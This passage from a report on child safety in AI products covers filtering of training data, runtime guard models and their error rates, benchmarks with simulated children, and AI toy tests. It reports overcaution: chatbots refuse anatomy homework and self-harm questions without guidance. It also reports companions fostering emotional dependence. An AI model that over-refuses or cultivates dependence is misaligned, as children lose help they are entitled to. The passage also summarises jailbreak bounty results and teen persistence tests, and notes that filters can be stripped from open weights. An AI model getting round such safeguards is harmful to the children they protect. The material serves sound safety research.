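The researchers used this method to filter two public collections, one of 2.3 million pictures and one of 34 million pictures containing faces. They estimate that about 9,800 child images remained in the smaller collection and 519,000 in the larger. They then trained generators from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions of each.

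Testing with real CSAM would have been unethical and illegal, so Creţu and colleagues used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. Glasses, like nudity, can change how readily a viewer recognises someone as a child. As with CSAM, the generator must combine something the developer tried to remove with something still in the data. Human raters judged whether each picture showed a child wearing glasses.

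The study measures difficulty by the number of attempts a user needs. Let r be the probability that one attempt succeeds. The probability that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − r)ⁿ, so the difficulty is the smallest n for which

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ α

where α is a chosen probability of at least one success. Creţu and colleagues set it at 95%. Suppose that 23% of attempts succeed. After 11 attempts the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.77¹¹, or 94.4%, which falls just short. After 12 attempts it is 95.7%, so n is 12. For n to reach 1,000, the success rate would have to drop to about 0.3%.

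A developer can also convert the number of attempts, n, into time by multiplying it by the time each picture takes and adding any time spent altering the model. The developer might call a model secure if the total came to 20 years.

The filtered models fell far short of that. With filtering, n was 12 for the smaller collection and 9 for the larger, only a few more than without it. For a more determined user, n was 9 and 7. The larger collection gave the lower numbers, which is a bad sign for commercial models because they are trained on far more pictures than either collection contains.

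Filtering did raise the apparent age of the children in the pictures. Raters judged them to be seven or eight on average in the unfiltered models' pictures and about 15 in the filtered models' pictures. After the researchers allowed for differences in style and quality, the gap was at least six years. If the same shift occurred with real abuse images, it might spare younger children, but a sexual image of a 15-year-old is still CSAM.

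Retraining the filtered models restored nearly all of the lost ability. Filtering also did not significantly affect whether someone could adapt a model to depict a particular child, the case that matters most to a bullied pupil. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering out images of children gives limited protection when the weights are private and none when they are public.

One part of the study is more encouraging for companies that keep their weights private. To imitate a perfect filter on training data, the researchers tried to make an existing generator draw a cartoon character that first appeared after the generator was trained. Prompts alone never worked, but retraining did. Better detection of children in training data might therefore help a good deal in a closed product. But the character was entirely absent from the training data, and no current detector comes close to finding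 every image of a child.

Filtering out children also had side effects. In the collection of faces, it probably removed most pictures of playgrounds, since children are the people most often photographed there. The resulting model was worse at drawing playgrounds. Both filtered models drew older women when asked for a "mother", and one also drew "woman" and "mother" more often as paintings or in other artificial styles. A filter that made fewer false detections fixed some of these problems and created others.

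The study tests whether a generator can combine two ideas when the developer has removed most examples of one. It doesn't measure anyone's ability to produce CSAM, which is more complex than a picture of a child in glasses. The test pictures mostly showed faces and clothed bodies. The study also tests this removal without the other safeguards a real product would normally have.

They also did not test the option that a maker of children's products would probably choose, which is to keep the children and remove the adult sexual content. A story illustrator for seven-year-olds has to be able to draw children that age but has no use for pornography. The evidence on this option is mixed. *No Safe Dose* found that nudity responds well to filtering, but Creţu and colleagues cite work showing that Stable Diffusion 2 could still produce explicit pictures after its developers had filtered out images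 that scored high for explicit content. Earlier researchers who removed every picture of a person got a model that they could not prompt into drawing people. That would prevent the harm, but the illustrator would no longer be able to draw children.

### Romance, flattery and dependence

On Character.AI, a service where users write chatbot characters for others to talk to, much of the romance comes from the character descriptions. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) reports that 63% of the popular chatbots studied had descriptions that set up an intimate relationship with the user, and 26% had descriptions based on an imbalance of power, such as that between a boss and an employee. Even if a developer removed every romance novel from the training data, the model would still get its role from these descriptions. The company running the service can much more easily forbid such descriptions for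 young users.

Dependence is harder still to trace to any particular text. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a companion called Alaric that told a participant, "You mean so much to me, and it hurts to see you remain stuck". A caring relative might say the same. The researchers think such replies may reinforce a user's reliance on the chatbot, and they saw participants become dependent after repeatedly confiding in one and getting support. Each reply may be harmless on its own, but the harm builds up over weeks, so a developer can't find it by scoring documents one at a time.

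*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, defines dependence by what users neglect for the chatbot, not just by how often they use it. One user described having a panic attack after waking up to find the site down. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) draws on the exact words that companions wrote to 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with them, and identifies three broad kinds of chatbot behaviour that shaped their experiences. These are small studies of people who already used companions heavily, so they can't show how common dependence is. Both attribute the problem to how the chatbot behaves over time and how its maker designed it.

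Rathi and Radford treat filtering for character traits as a separate research direction from filtering for dangerous abilities, and call the traits "fuzzy". Flattery probably comes more from fine-tuning, when people reward the answers they like, than from any set of documents. A company that wants a less clingy chatbot would do better to change those rewards, the character descriptions and the design of the product. Removing affection from the training data, if that were possible, would produce a tutor that cannot comfort a child who has failed a test.

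### What a model loses along with the material

Suppose a girl tells her AI homework tutor that her uncle has a secret game and she mustn't tell her mother about it. Most adults would be alarmed, but a model that had learned nothing about abuse might respond as if the secret were a surprise party and offer to help plan it. A model that had learned nothing about suicide could fail to detect the risk in a boy's remark that everyone would be better off without him, and a model without sexual content could be unable to help a 12-year-old who asks what is happening to her body.

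Nobody appears to have directly tested how filtering affects a model's response to a child's disclosure or its ability to teach sex education. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) provides the nearest evidence. It found that filtering toxic text from training data lowered models' scores on questions in most subjects, including subjects unrelated to toxicity. The models that produced the least toxic text were also worse at recognising toxic text. A heavily filtered tutor might miss disclosures for the same reason, though a disclosure rarely contains toxic words.

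Filters also remove useful material by mistake. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, note that a text can discuss a slur without insulting anyone. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, cites two studies in which removing toxic text marginalised minority groups, because it affected dialects and mentions of minority identities. A gay 14-year-old looking for advice could be badly served by a model trained on the remaining text.

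In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for keeping some of the bad material. They trained models of about a billion weights on clean web text mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They then tried to correct the models and scored the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100.

Before any correction, the model with 10% toxic data did worse than the model with clean data, scoring 49.5 on one test against 41.4. It did better after a standard form of fine-tuning on people's preferences, which lowered its score to 27.5 and the clean model's to 38.9. The gap was wider with steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals as it writes. Weak steering lowered the score to 16.3 for the model with toxic data and 36.3 for the clean model, with little harm to general ability. More than 10% toxic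 data made the steered models worse again.

Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores ideas. It has more ideas to represent than separate directions to represent them in, so the ideas overlap. An idea that appears rarely in training overlaps heavily with others, so suppressing it disturbs them too. With more toxic examples in training, toxicity gets a more distinct direction, which a developer can suppress with less effect on other ideas.

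The result depends on the correction being made and lasting. A toy maker that downloaded the uncorrected model would have a worse model than one trained on clean data, and further fine-tuning can undo a correction. The experiment does suggest that the cleanest possible data won't necessarily produce a kind tutor. But it concerned abusive language in small models, so it isn't a reason to keep pornography or instructions for self-harm in the training data.

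In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the knowledge in the training data but change how it was presented. They filtered the data and had a language model rewrite harmful web pages to explain what was wrong with them. One page offered a postcard of a lynching as a historical curiosity. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture, and a parent explains that racism led people to do terrible things. They also added lessons in ethics and examples of polite refusals, and tagged the remaining unsafe passages so that the finished model could avoid such content.

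With all these measures, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 8.4% of the time, down from 38.8%. The 1.7-billion-weight model did as well as before on standard tests of ability but refused somewhat too many harmless requests. Much of the drop probably came from the rewriting and the lessons rather than the filtering, since EleutherAI notes that both Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones, even after safety training. The timing of such lessons also matters. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), models in ordinary use benefited when the safety material entered at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through.

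*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) introduces KIDLlama, a model trained to answer in ways that suit a child's stage of development, rather than to have no information about difficult subjects. This approach is appealing for a children's product because a nine-year-old will hear about suicide, war and sex from somebody, and parents and teachers usually try to explain such things at the child's level.

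A company can also store the sensitive knowledge somewhere other than the tutor's weights. EleutherAI suggests that the company running a filtered model could give trusted users access to a database of sensitive material, since the model can still use information it is given. A supplier could adapt this by having the tutor consult a few vetted pages on puberty whenever a child asks about it. A separate filter could recognise disclosures, but it would need to have learned about what it is meant to catch, as Bogen and colleagues observe of filters in general.

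## How do runtime filters work, and how often do they fail?

Runtime filters can catch harmful material that was never in a model's weights, but they have to recognise it almost instantly from a few lines of text.

### From the child's message to the answer

One filter checks the child's message, often together with the last few turns of the conversation, before the message reaches the model. Another checks the model's answer. A product that searches the web can also check each page before the model reads it.

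The supplier has to decide how much of an answer to check at a time. A filter that waits for the whole answer can judge every sentence in context, but the child sees nothing until the check is over. Many chatbots instead stream their answers, showing the words as the model produces them. The filter then has to judge an unfinished answer, and may stop it when the child has already read half. Software can delete text from a screen but not speech a child has already heard, so the maker of a talking toy has good reason to check at least each full sentence before the toy says it.

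When a filter finds a problem, the software can block the message, alert an adult or add a helpline number to the answer. It can also have a model rewrite the answer in a safer form.

ChatGPT uses most of these measures. OpenAI (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. To detect CSAM, it uses a classifier made by Thorn and blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material online. A blocklist catches only material that someone has already identified, while a classifier can also detect new material. When a conversation shows signs of acute distress, ChatGPT can switch to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, so that the user gets a more careful reply instead of a block. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive alerts in some high-risk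 situations, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds eating disorders to the subjects that can trigger an alert.

### How a developer trains a guard model

Developers often call the classifier in a runtime filter a guard model. To train one, a developer writes a policy that defines each category of harm, collects example messages and answers, and has people or a larger model label them. The developer then fine-tunes a small model to reproduce the labels and tests it on examples it has not seen. The guard has to be small and fast because it runs on every message.

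*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, from the University of Michigan, describes KIDGuardLlama, a guard made for children's products. It scores an answer from 1 to 5 on matters such as safety, emotional support and whether a child could follow it. The researchers trained it to copy the scores of a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On new examples it gave the same score as DeepSeek 80% of the time and came within one point 96% of the time. But nobody has checked DeepSeek's scores directly against those of child-development experts, so the guard may also have learned any misjudgements in them.

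A supplier without labelled examples can use a guard model that applies a written policy. OpenAI has published policies for teenagers' products, written as prompts for its open-weight guard model gpt-oss-safeguard. They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent role-play, and age-restricted goods. A supplier can edit the wording to suit younger children and use the same policy to block messages live or to review them afterwards. This is much easier than training a guard, but a written definition of harm worked badly on real documents in Anthropic's filtering experiments, so the supplier should test the policy on real messages from children.

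### Missed blocks and false blocks

A guard typically scores each message by how likely it is to be harmful, and the supplier chooses the threshold above which the software acts. As in data filtering, a lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also flags more harmless ones, and only a better guard can reduce both missed harmful messages and false alarms.

Suppose children send a product a million messages a day, and one in a thousand is harmful. Suppose also that the filter misses 5% of the harmful messages and blocks 1% of the harmless ones.

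| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Each day, the filter lets 50 harmful messages through and blocks 10,940 messages, 91% of them by mistake. The share of mistakes is so high because harmless messages are so common that the 1% wrongly blocked is about ten times the total number of harmful messages.

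In general, if p is the share of messages that are harmful, m the share of harmful messages that the filter misses, and f the share of harmless messages that it blocks, then

mistaken share of blocks = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + (1 − m)p]

If one message in a hundred were harmful, 51% of the same filter's blocks would be mistakes. If one in a thousand were harmful, the filter would have to block fewer than about one in a thousand harmless messages for most of its blocks to be correct.

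The rates in the example are realistic. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) reports how well eight models recognised harmful answers to children. For ages 7 to 12, GPT-4o did best, finding 93.2% of the harmful answers. Of the answers it flagged, 85.5% were harmful, compared with one in eleven in the example above. Those figures and its overall accuracy of 98.8% imply that about 5% of the answers in the test were harmful and that GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 0.9% of the rest. In a product where one message in a thousand is harmful, a detector with the same error rates would be wrong in nine out of ten of its blocks. A supplier comparing filters should therefore ask for the two error rates separately and estimate how much harmful material its own users are likely to send.

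Lowering the threshold can soon block far more additional harmless messages than harmful ones. Suppose that it cuts missed blocks from 5% to 2% and raises false blocks from 1% to 3%. The filter now stops 30 more harmful messages a day and 19,980 more harmless ones, or 666 for each extra catch. That may be acceptable for sexual content in a toy for four-year-olds, where a false block means only that the toy changes the subject. It would not be acceptable if every block sent an email to a teacher. Even at the original threshold, the product would send nearly 11,000 alerts a day, and teachers who learn that nine in ten are false alarms will stop opening them. A supplier can avoid this by setting a different threshold for each kind of harm, and a higher one for alerts than for blocks.

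Checking both the message and the answer helps, but less than it would if the two filters made their mistakes independently. A harmless question about anatomy gets an answer about anatomy, and a filter that blocks one will probably block the other. With independent mistakes, only 5% of 5% of harmful exchanges would get past both filters, or two or three a day instead of 50, and false blocks would almost double, to about 19,900.

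### Choosing stricter settings by age

ChatGPT decides which accounts get stricter settings partly through age prediction, which estimates whether a user is under 18 from how they use their account. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the account's age, the times of day it is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age among the signals. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics the user talks about.

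If ChatGPT estimates that a user is under 18, it moves the account to a teenage version. This version reduces sexual, romantic or violent role-play, as well as graphic violence, risky viral challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting or body shaming. Under the rules that OpenAI updated in August 2026, ChatGPT also should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage them to depend on it emotionally or imply that it has feelings.

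The age prediction can override a false date of birth, but it only sorts people into two groups, under 18 or 18 and over. A nine-year-old who claimed to be twenty would, at best, get settings meant for 13- to 17-year-olds.

Age prediction makes the same two kinds of error as a filter. The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI's system mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases. With about 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be about 12 million young people. The figure comes from reporting on a planned adult mode, since postponed, and OpenAI says it keeps refining the system, so the current rate may be different. If the rate still held, teenage settings that caught 95% of harmful messages would catch only about 84% of those involving teenagers, because the settings would not apply to teenagers mistaken for adults. The adult settings might still stop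 some of the harmful messages involving those teenagers.

The opposite error puts adults in the teenage version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that this was happening as the feature spread around the world. OpenAI applies the safer settings when it is unsure of a user's age, accepting more of this error to reduce the other. An adult can correct the mistake by sending a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company, which deletes it within seven days. A 14-year-old mistaken for an adult has little reason to report it. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, points out that it is also not known how well OpenAI detects teenagers who use ChatGPT without logging in.

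### Tests with simulated children

A filter has less to catch when the model gives fewer bad answers. Most child-safety tests measure the model alone, outside any product. Researchers send it questions a child might ask and grade the answers.

Jiao and colleagues wrote 200 such prompts, half for ages 7 to 12 and half for ages 13 to 17, adapting some from collections designed to trick models. Many prompts in the younger set were about pranks and petty lawbreaking, and many in the older set were about mental health. The average rate of safe answers ranged from 71.5% for Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, to 95% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also graded each answer from 0 (a firm refusal with an explanation or advice) to 5 (active encouragement). A bare "I can't help with that" scored 1 because it gives a child no reason to stop asking.

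*SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 open-weight models with prompts for three age groups, from toddlers to 18-year-olds, and scored them from 0 to 5. The averages ranged from 3.26 to 4.61. The model with the lowest average had only 135 million weights, which matters for toys that run a model on their own chip and may have room only for a small one. More talkative and engaging models also tended to be less age-appropriate. The paper reports 1,283 prompts, but its counts for each type of behaviour add up to 1,186. It is also unclear who did the scoring, because the paper names both child psychologists and another language model.

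Newer models have superseded all the models in these two studies, so the studies' scores are weak evidence about a product on sale in late 2026. The best newer evidence comes from KIDBench, which covers ages 7 to 11 and which the Michigan researchers published in May 2026 alongside their guard. They wrote 500 questions in ten categories, based on what parents and teachers had said online about what children ask, and put each question to 13 models in three ways. The first gave no sign that a child was asking. The second added a clue, such as a mention of a school friend. The third stated the child's age range in the system prompt.

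Without any clue to the user's age, the models averaged between 2.74 and 3.31 out of 5. A clue raised the score by 0.89 points on average, and stating the age raised it by 1.67. With the age stated, every model scored above 3.8, and the best reached 4.98. This is about the easiest safeguard to add to a homework tutor, since the supplier only needs to put a sentence in the system prompt. A general chatbot has to learn or guess the age first.

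A model that generally gives good advice can still send a child to the wrong person. In a separate analysis of 65 answers to questions in which a parent or relative might be the one causing harm, about a quarter told the child, without qualification, to talk to a parent or relative. Only 31% explicitly suggested an adult who was not involved. The girl whose uncle has a secret game is in this situation, and a filter that looks for harmful words would let the bad advice through.

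The researchers also had one model play a child and ask five questions in a row, across 100 scenarios. Quality often fell as the conversation went on, and the average worst drop reached 0.96 points for one model, though the strongest models stayed fairly steady. Stating the child's age raised the scores but did not slow the decline. Most of the loss came from blunt refusals and a colder tone rather than harmful content.

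The researchers translated the questions into Mandarin, Hindi and Urdu. Scores in Urdu were significantly lower than in the other languages, especially for small models, but several stronger models did as well as in English or better. A supplier that sells one tutor in several countries would have to test it in each language.

The team also trained KIDLlama, its model for answering children, using some feedback from the guard. Three people compared 90 of its answers with those of the best existing model in the test. Each preferred KIDLlama's answer in 53 to 56 cases and the other model's in 27 to 37. These human judgements matter because the same DeepSeek model guided the training and marked the automatic tests. The children in the long conversations were simulated, and real children may be more persistent or harder to understand.

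KORA, another child-safety testing project, found a similar effect of age. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports that models failed nearly half of the scenarios on average, and that telling them the child's age raised scores by 26 points out of 100. Some newer models scored lower than older ones. GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2, and Google's Gemini 3 models scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

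### Tests of whole products

A finished product adds a system prompt and usually filters, which should make it perform better than a bare model. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* tested 11 apps on their default settings, with an AI playing a child aged 10 to 12 or 13 to 17. Of 1,144 conversations, 47% received a failing grade. Most apps responded well when the simulated child raised something explicit, such as sexual abuse or hate speech, but they did worse when the wording wasn't obviously concerning. Seven of the 11 coached a child on getting closer to a man in his twenties, and ten took down a full name, home address and school routine without cautioning the child.

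A filter that scores one message at a time will tend to miss these cases, because each sentence is harmless by itself. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models recognise a risk to a child before it becomes explicit harm. KORA also audited each app's sign-up, settings, policies and safety features, which looked better than the conversations did, so judging a product by its list of safeguards can mislead. The conversations were short and in English, and another AI graded them, so the 47% is not an estimate of how often real children meet harm.

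A product can also pass a test one day and fail it the next. Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) reports that Google could not reproduce failures that Common Sense Media had found. (Common Sense Media receives money from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, but says its funders have no role in testing.) AI search can answer the same question differently each time, so both accounts could be accurate. A tester has to ask each question many times to measure how often the safeguards fail.

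### AI toys on sale

Most of the public evidence on toys comes from PIRG, an American consumer group that publishes a toy-safety report before Christmas each year. In 2025 it bought four AI toys. One could not hold an internet connection long enough to test, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider, and three of the four relied at least partly on a version of ChatGPT. *AI toy dangers abound and parents should be vigilant, new report warns* (Combs, 2025) describes the worst, a teddy bear called Kumma, which explained how to light a match and discussed sexual subjects in depth. An extract from PIRG's report published by FlowingData (2025) shows that Kumma also introduced sexual ideas the testers had not mentioned. Some of the toys had safeguards that worked better, but PIRG found that the safeguards varied widely and sometimes broke down altogether.

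FoloToy, which makes the Kumma bear, suspended sales of its AI toys for a time. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that when PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long. A maker can evidently improve a toy a great deal within a year, probably without training a new model.

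Alilo, whose plastic bunny is for children as young as three, had less success. It said in December 2025 that it was conducting a detailed review, but in 2026 the bunny again gave sexually explicit answers. So did the GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed toy that also listed ten places to look for knives at home. In both toys the filters became less reliable as conversations continued. This is probably because a filter that checks only the latest message can't detect where a conversation is heading, and because a long conversation gives the model more text to follow besides its original instructions.

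A filter can also fail because its policy was written for adults, as the knives example shows. An adult who asks a chatbot where people usually keep knives or plastic bags wants to tidy a kitchen, so a filter designed for adults should let the answer through. The same answer is dangerous when it comes from a toy for three-year-olds. The toy maker needs a policy written for small children, because a more accurate filter for adult harms would not help.

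Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media tested three popular AI toys around the same time. All three had safeguards on sensitive subjects, yet Common Sense Media (2026) judged 27% of their responses unsuitable for children, including some about self-harm, drugs and unsafe role-play. Testers at both organisations were looking for failures, so children will meet fewer of them in ordinary play. Still, the tests show that toys were sold with faults that a few hours of conversation could find.

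Shops have since reacted faster than some of the makers. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew the toys PIRG had criticised, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026). On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s until independent tests show they are safe. Ten days later, Amazon was removing many AI toys and introducing safety checks for new ones, according to *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026).

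### When a filter blocks a reasonable question

A filter can fail by letting harmful material through or by blocking a harmless question. The first kind of failure makes the news, but usually only the child knows about the second, which leaves their question unanswered. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, 2026) tested for both. The researchers used a program to generate and refine prompts in seven areas of risk, from pornography to fraud. People then typed the prompts into ChatGPT from a child's account while the researchers monitored the linked parent's inbox.

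The little harmful content that got through was mostly health advice unsuitable for a child, or sexual content that avoided explicit words. False blocks were common, though the researchers give no rate. ChatGPT refused homework questions about anatomy, history questions that quoted a slur, and questions about how to avoid being hacked. It refused most often when a question contained a word associated with a forbidden subject, even if the question was plainly educational. Parents were not told about these refusals. They also got no alerts about privacy, fraud, hate speech or malicious software, and only occasional alerts about physical harm, pornography and health.

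OpenAI has changed its teenage version since then, and the researchers used prompts written by an AI rather than by children. But the pattern is easy to understand, because a classifier learns that certain words often appear in harmful messages, and the same words appear in biology homework.

Filters probably refuse harmless questions about identity too. The study can't show how often ChatGPT refuses a child's questions about being gay or transgender, because its seven areas did not include them. But filters on training data have made this mistake, removing harmless mentions of minority identities as toxic. A runtime guard trained on similar labels could refuse a 14-year-old who asks whether it is normal to like girls, and she might well take the refusal to mean that it isn't.

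The evidence on requests for help is stronger. In KIDBench, when nothing showed that the user was a child, 84% of the models' answers to questions about self-harm and mental health included a refusal without adequate guidance. The models themselves refused, without a separate filter, but a filter that replaces the answer with "I can't talk about that" has the same effect on the child. A test that looks only for harmful content counts such a reply as a success, but a child who has worked up the courage to ask may conclude that the subject is shameful or that nobody will discuss it.

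A supplier can reduce this damage without loosening the filter. Ersoz and colleagues recommend giving a safer, age-appropriate answer when a question could be educational, and sending parents a summary of harmless questions the product refused so that they can adjust the settings. Both ideas make sense for anatomy homework. The summary needs more care with teenagers, because it could reveal a child's sexuality or a disclosure of abuse to the parent the child is hiding it from.

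## Which approach holds up better when someone tries to get round it?

A child who gets a refusal can ask again in different words, and an adult who wants illegal images of children may keep trying for weeks. How well each approach holds up depends mainly on what the person can access. As long as the company runs the model on its own computers, a filter is the better barrier against most harms, because nobody outside the company can switch it off. Someone who has a copy of the weights can run the model without the filter, and then only removal still makes the material harder to get.

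### People and the access they have

A curious child asks whatever comes to mind and isn't trying to get round anything. A determined teenager wants one particular answer, will spend an evening trying to get it, and can copy a trick somebody else has posted. An adult offender wants material such as CSAM, may have money and technical skill, and doesn't need a children's product to get it.

Most users can only chat with the model. Some developers also offer a fine-tuning service, which trains a model further on a customer's examples while the weights stay on the developer's computers. A talking toy that runs its own model has the weights stored on a chip inside it, though the toy's owner may not be able to read them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

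| Access | Who is likely to have it | Runtime filter | Weight-level removal | Which holds up better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | All three | Stays on, but a skilled person can get past it given time | Rewording a question can't bring back missing facts, but most harms need no special facts | Filter for most harms, removal for specialised facts |
| Fine-tuning service | Adult offender, or a supplier with honest reasons | Stays on if the developer keeps running it | Retraining on the right material can restore the knowledge | Filter |
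| Device in hand | Curious child, determined teenager | Stays on until someone gets into the software | Same as for chat until someone extracts the weights | Same as for chat, then removal |
| Downloaded weights | Adult offender, a few teenagers | Gone | Makes the knowledge slower and dearer to restore | Removal |

Nobody appears to have compared the two approaches on a single children's product at every level of access. The rankings are based on experiments involving knowledge of weapons and medicine, and on who controls each part of the system.

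### How children get past safeguards

Most tests of safeguards imitate an expert attacker, so there is little evidence about children. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of research on young people's safety with AI, cites studies in which children worked out how to get round moderation and reworded prompts to pass safeguards. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) warns that children can often get round parental controls, and cites work in which children as young as six were better than chatbots at thinking up loopholes. These findings show that children get round safeguards, but not how often they succeed against a modern filter.

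According to *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), some tests meant to imitate children use machine-written prompts that sound more like an adult instructing a chatbot than a young person talking. A filter could score well on those tests and still miss what a real 12-year-old types.

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured something closer to ordinary persistence. Twelve clinicians helped to design the study and its 106 scenarios. A language model played a teenager aged 13 to 17 in 32,555 conversations with 18 recent chatbot models. Whenever a chatbot set a limit, the software copied the conversation, and the teenager accepted the limit in one copy and kept pressing in another. The copies were identical up to that point, so the researchers could attribute the difference in results to the teenager's behaviour.

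Pressing raised the failure rate by 11.9 percentage points for help with substance misuse, 11.8 for mental health diagnosis and 9.7 for advice about medication. The researchers then repeated the test with a system prompt that gave the user's age range and a set of rules for teenagers. The increase fell to 4.0 points for substance misuse, but only to 9.9 for mental health diagnosis and 7.7 for medication.

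Some of the models write out their reasoning before they reply, which gives a clue to what went wrong. In 6% of the cases examined, the reasoning mentioned a risk but delayed or left out a step the clinicians' criteria required, such as suggesting outside help, almost always because the teenager had already refused it.

Clinicians rated the simulated teenager as very or mostly realistic in a small sample of conversations, but no teenagers assessed it. Mock and colleagues also tested the models without a supplier's filters, so the figures show how well the models' own training holds up under pressure. Pleading should be less effective against a separate classifier, which only produces a score and isn't trained to please the user. Removal would have helped with some of the drug questions, because users can't extract a fact the model doesn't contain. It would have done little to prevent the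 diagnoses, which need only general medical knowledge.

Younger children may push past a limit without meaning to. In some of the simulated conversations in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, the child asks a series of innocent follow-up questions that gradually lead towards an explanation unsuitable for a seven-year-old. A filter that checks one message at a time will tend to miss this. Neither approach stops a child from opening a different app.

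### How long a strong filter lasts against experts

The best evidence on strong filters comes from Anthropic, which offered bounties to people who could get past its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first check uses very little compute and reads the model's internal signals as it writes. It flags about 5.5% of traffic as suspicious. For that traffic, a second model judges the answer together with the question, and the system combines the two scores. Reading both together helps because some answers look harmless on their own. In an earlier comparison, testers found serious gaps about half as often per attempt in a filter that read question and answer together as in one that checked them separately.

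The testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a subject. They had eight target questions. The researchers recorded a serious gap when one method drew out answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, the testers found one such gap, which took 30 hours to find. No method worked on all eight questions.

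The filter produced few false alarms. The researchers ran it silently alongside real traffic for a month from 1 December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. An earlier Anthropic system had refused 0.38%. At the new filter's rate, a product with a million messages a day would block 500 of them, including those it was right to block, compared with nearly 11,000 for the ordinary filter in the earlier worked example.

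Suppliers of children's products should not expect the same figures. Few people ask a chatbot about nerve agents, but children often ask about bodies, sadness and death, where harmful questions are much harder to tell from reasonable ones. The threshold for a serious gap was also set for weapons, where an attacker needs many detailed answers. One partial answer about a method of self-harm could hurt a child, but it would not have counted as a serious gap. Most suppliers also couldn't build the low-compute first check, because it needs access to signals inside the model.

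Experts do eventually get through. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that skilled testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an earlier version of the system, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The UK government's AI Security Institute has found them in every system it has tested. It also reports that the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two leading systems released six months apart in 2024–25. Computer Weekly reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. Protection still varies between companies, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, so a supplier's choice of developer matters.

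Filtering also has a theoretical limit. Ball (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no efficient outside filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) explains that this is because a filter has to decide quickly and with little computation, while the model can use far more computation on the same text.

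A curious child will not put in 30 hours of expert work or construct a prompt of that kind. A determined teenager probably won't either, but may be able to copy a method that someone else has found and posted. The company can then update the filter, usually much faster than a developer could retrain a model. For a product that children reach only through chat, the more pressing problem is therefore material that the filter fails to block in ordinary use.

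### Why a filter is no use once the weights are out

A runtime filter is not part of the weights, so someone who downloads the weights can run the model without it. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, likewise note that users can remove the classifiers that developers wrap around open-weight models. A developer can publish a good filter with its weights, and an honest toy maker will use it, but the developer cannot make anyone else use it or recall the copies.

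According to the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*, modified text models without safeguards are widespread, and people already use open image generators to produce illegal content. A filter in a homework tutor, however good, has no effect on someone running a different model at home.

### *Deep Ignorance*

EleutherAI worked with UK AISI and the University of Oxford on *Deep Ignorance*, the most thorough public test of whether removal holds up in models with open weights. They wanted a model without the knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Testing for that knowledge directly would be dangerous, so they used a stand-in called WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on related but fairly harmless science, and about 24,000 scientific papers on the same topics.

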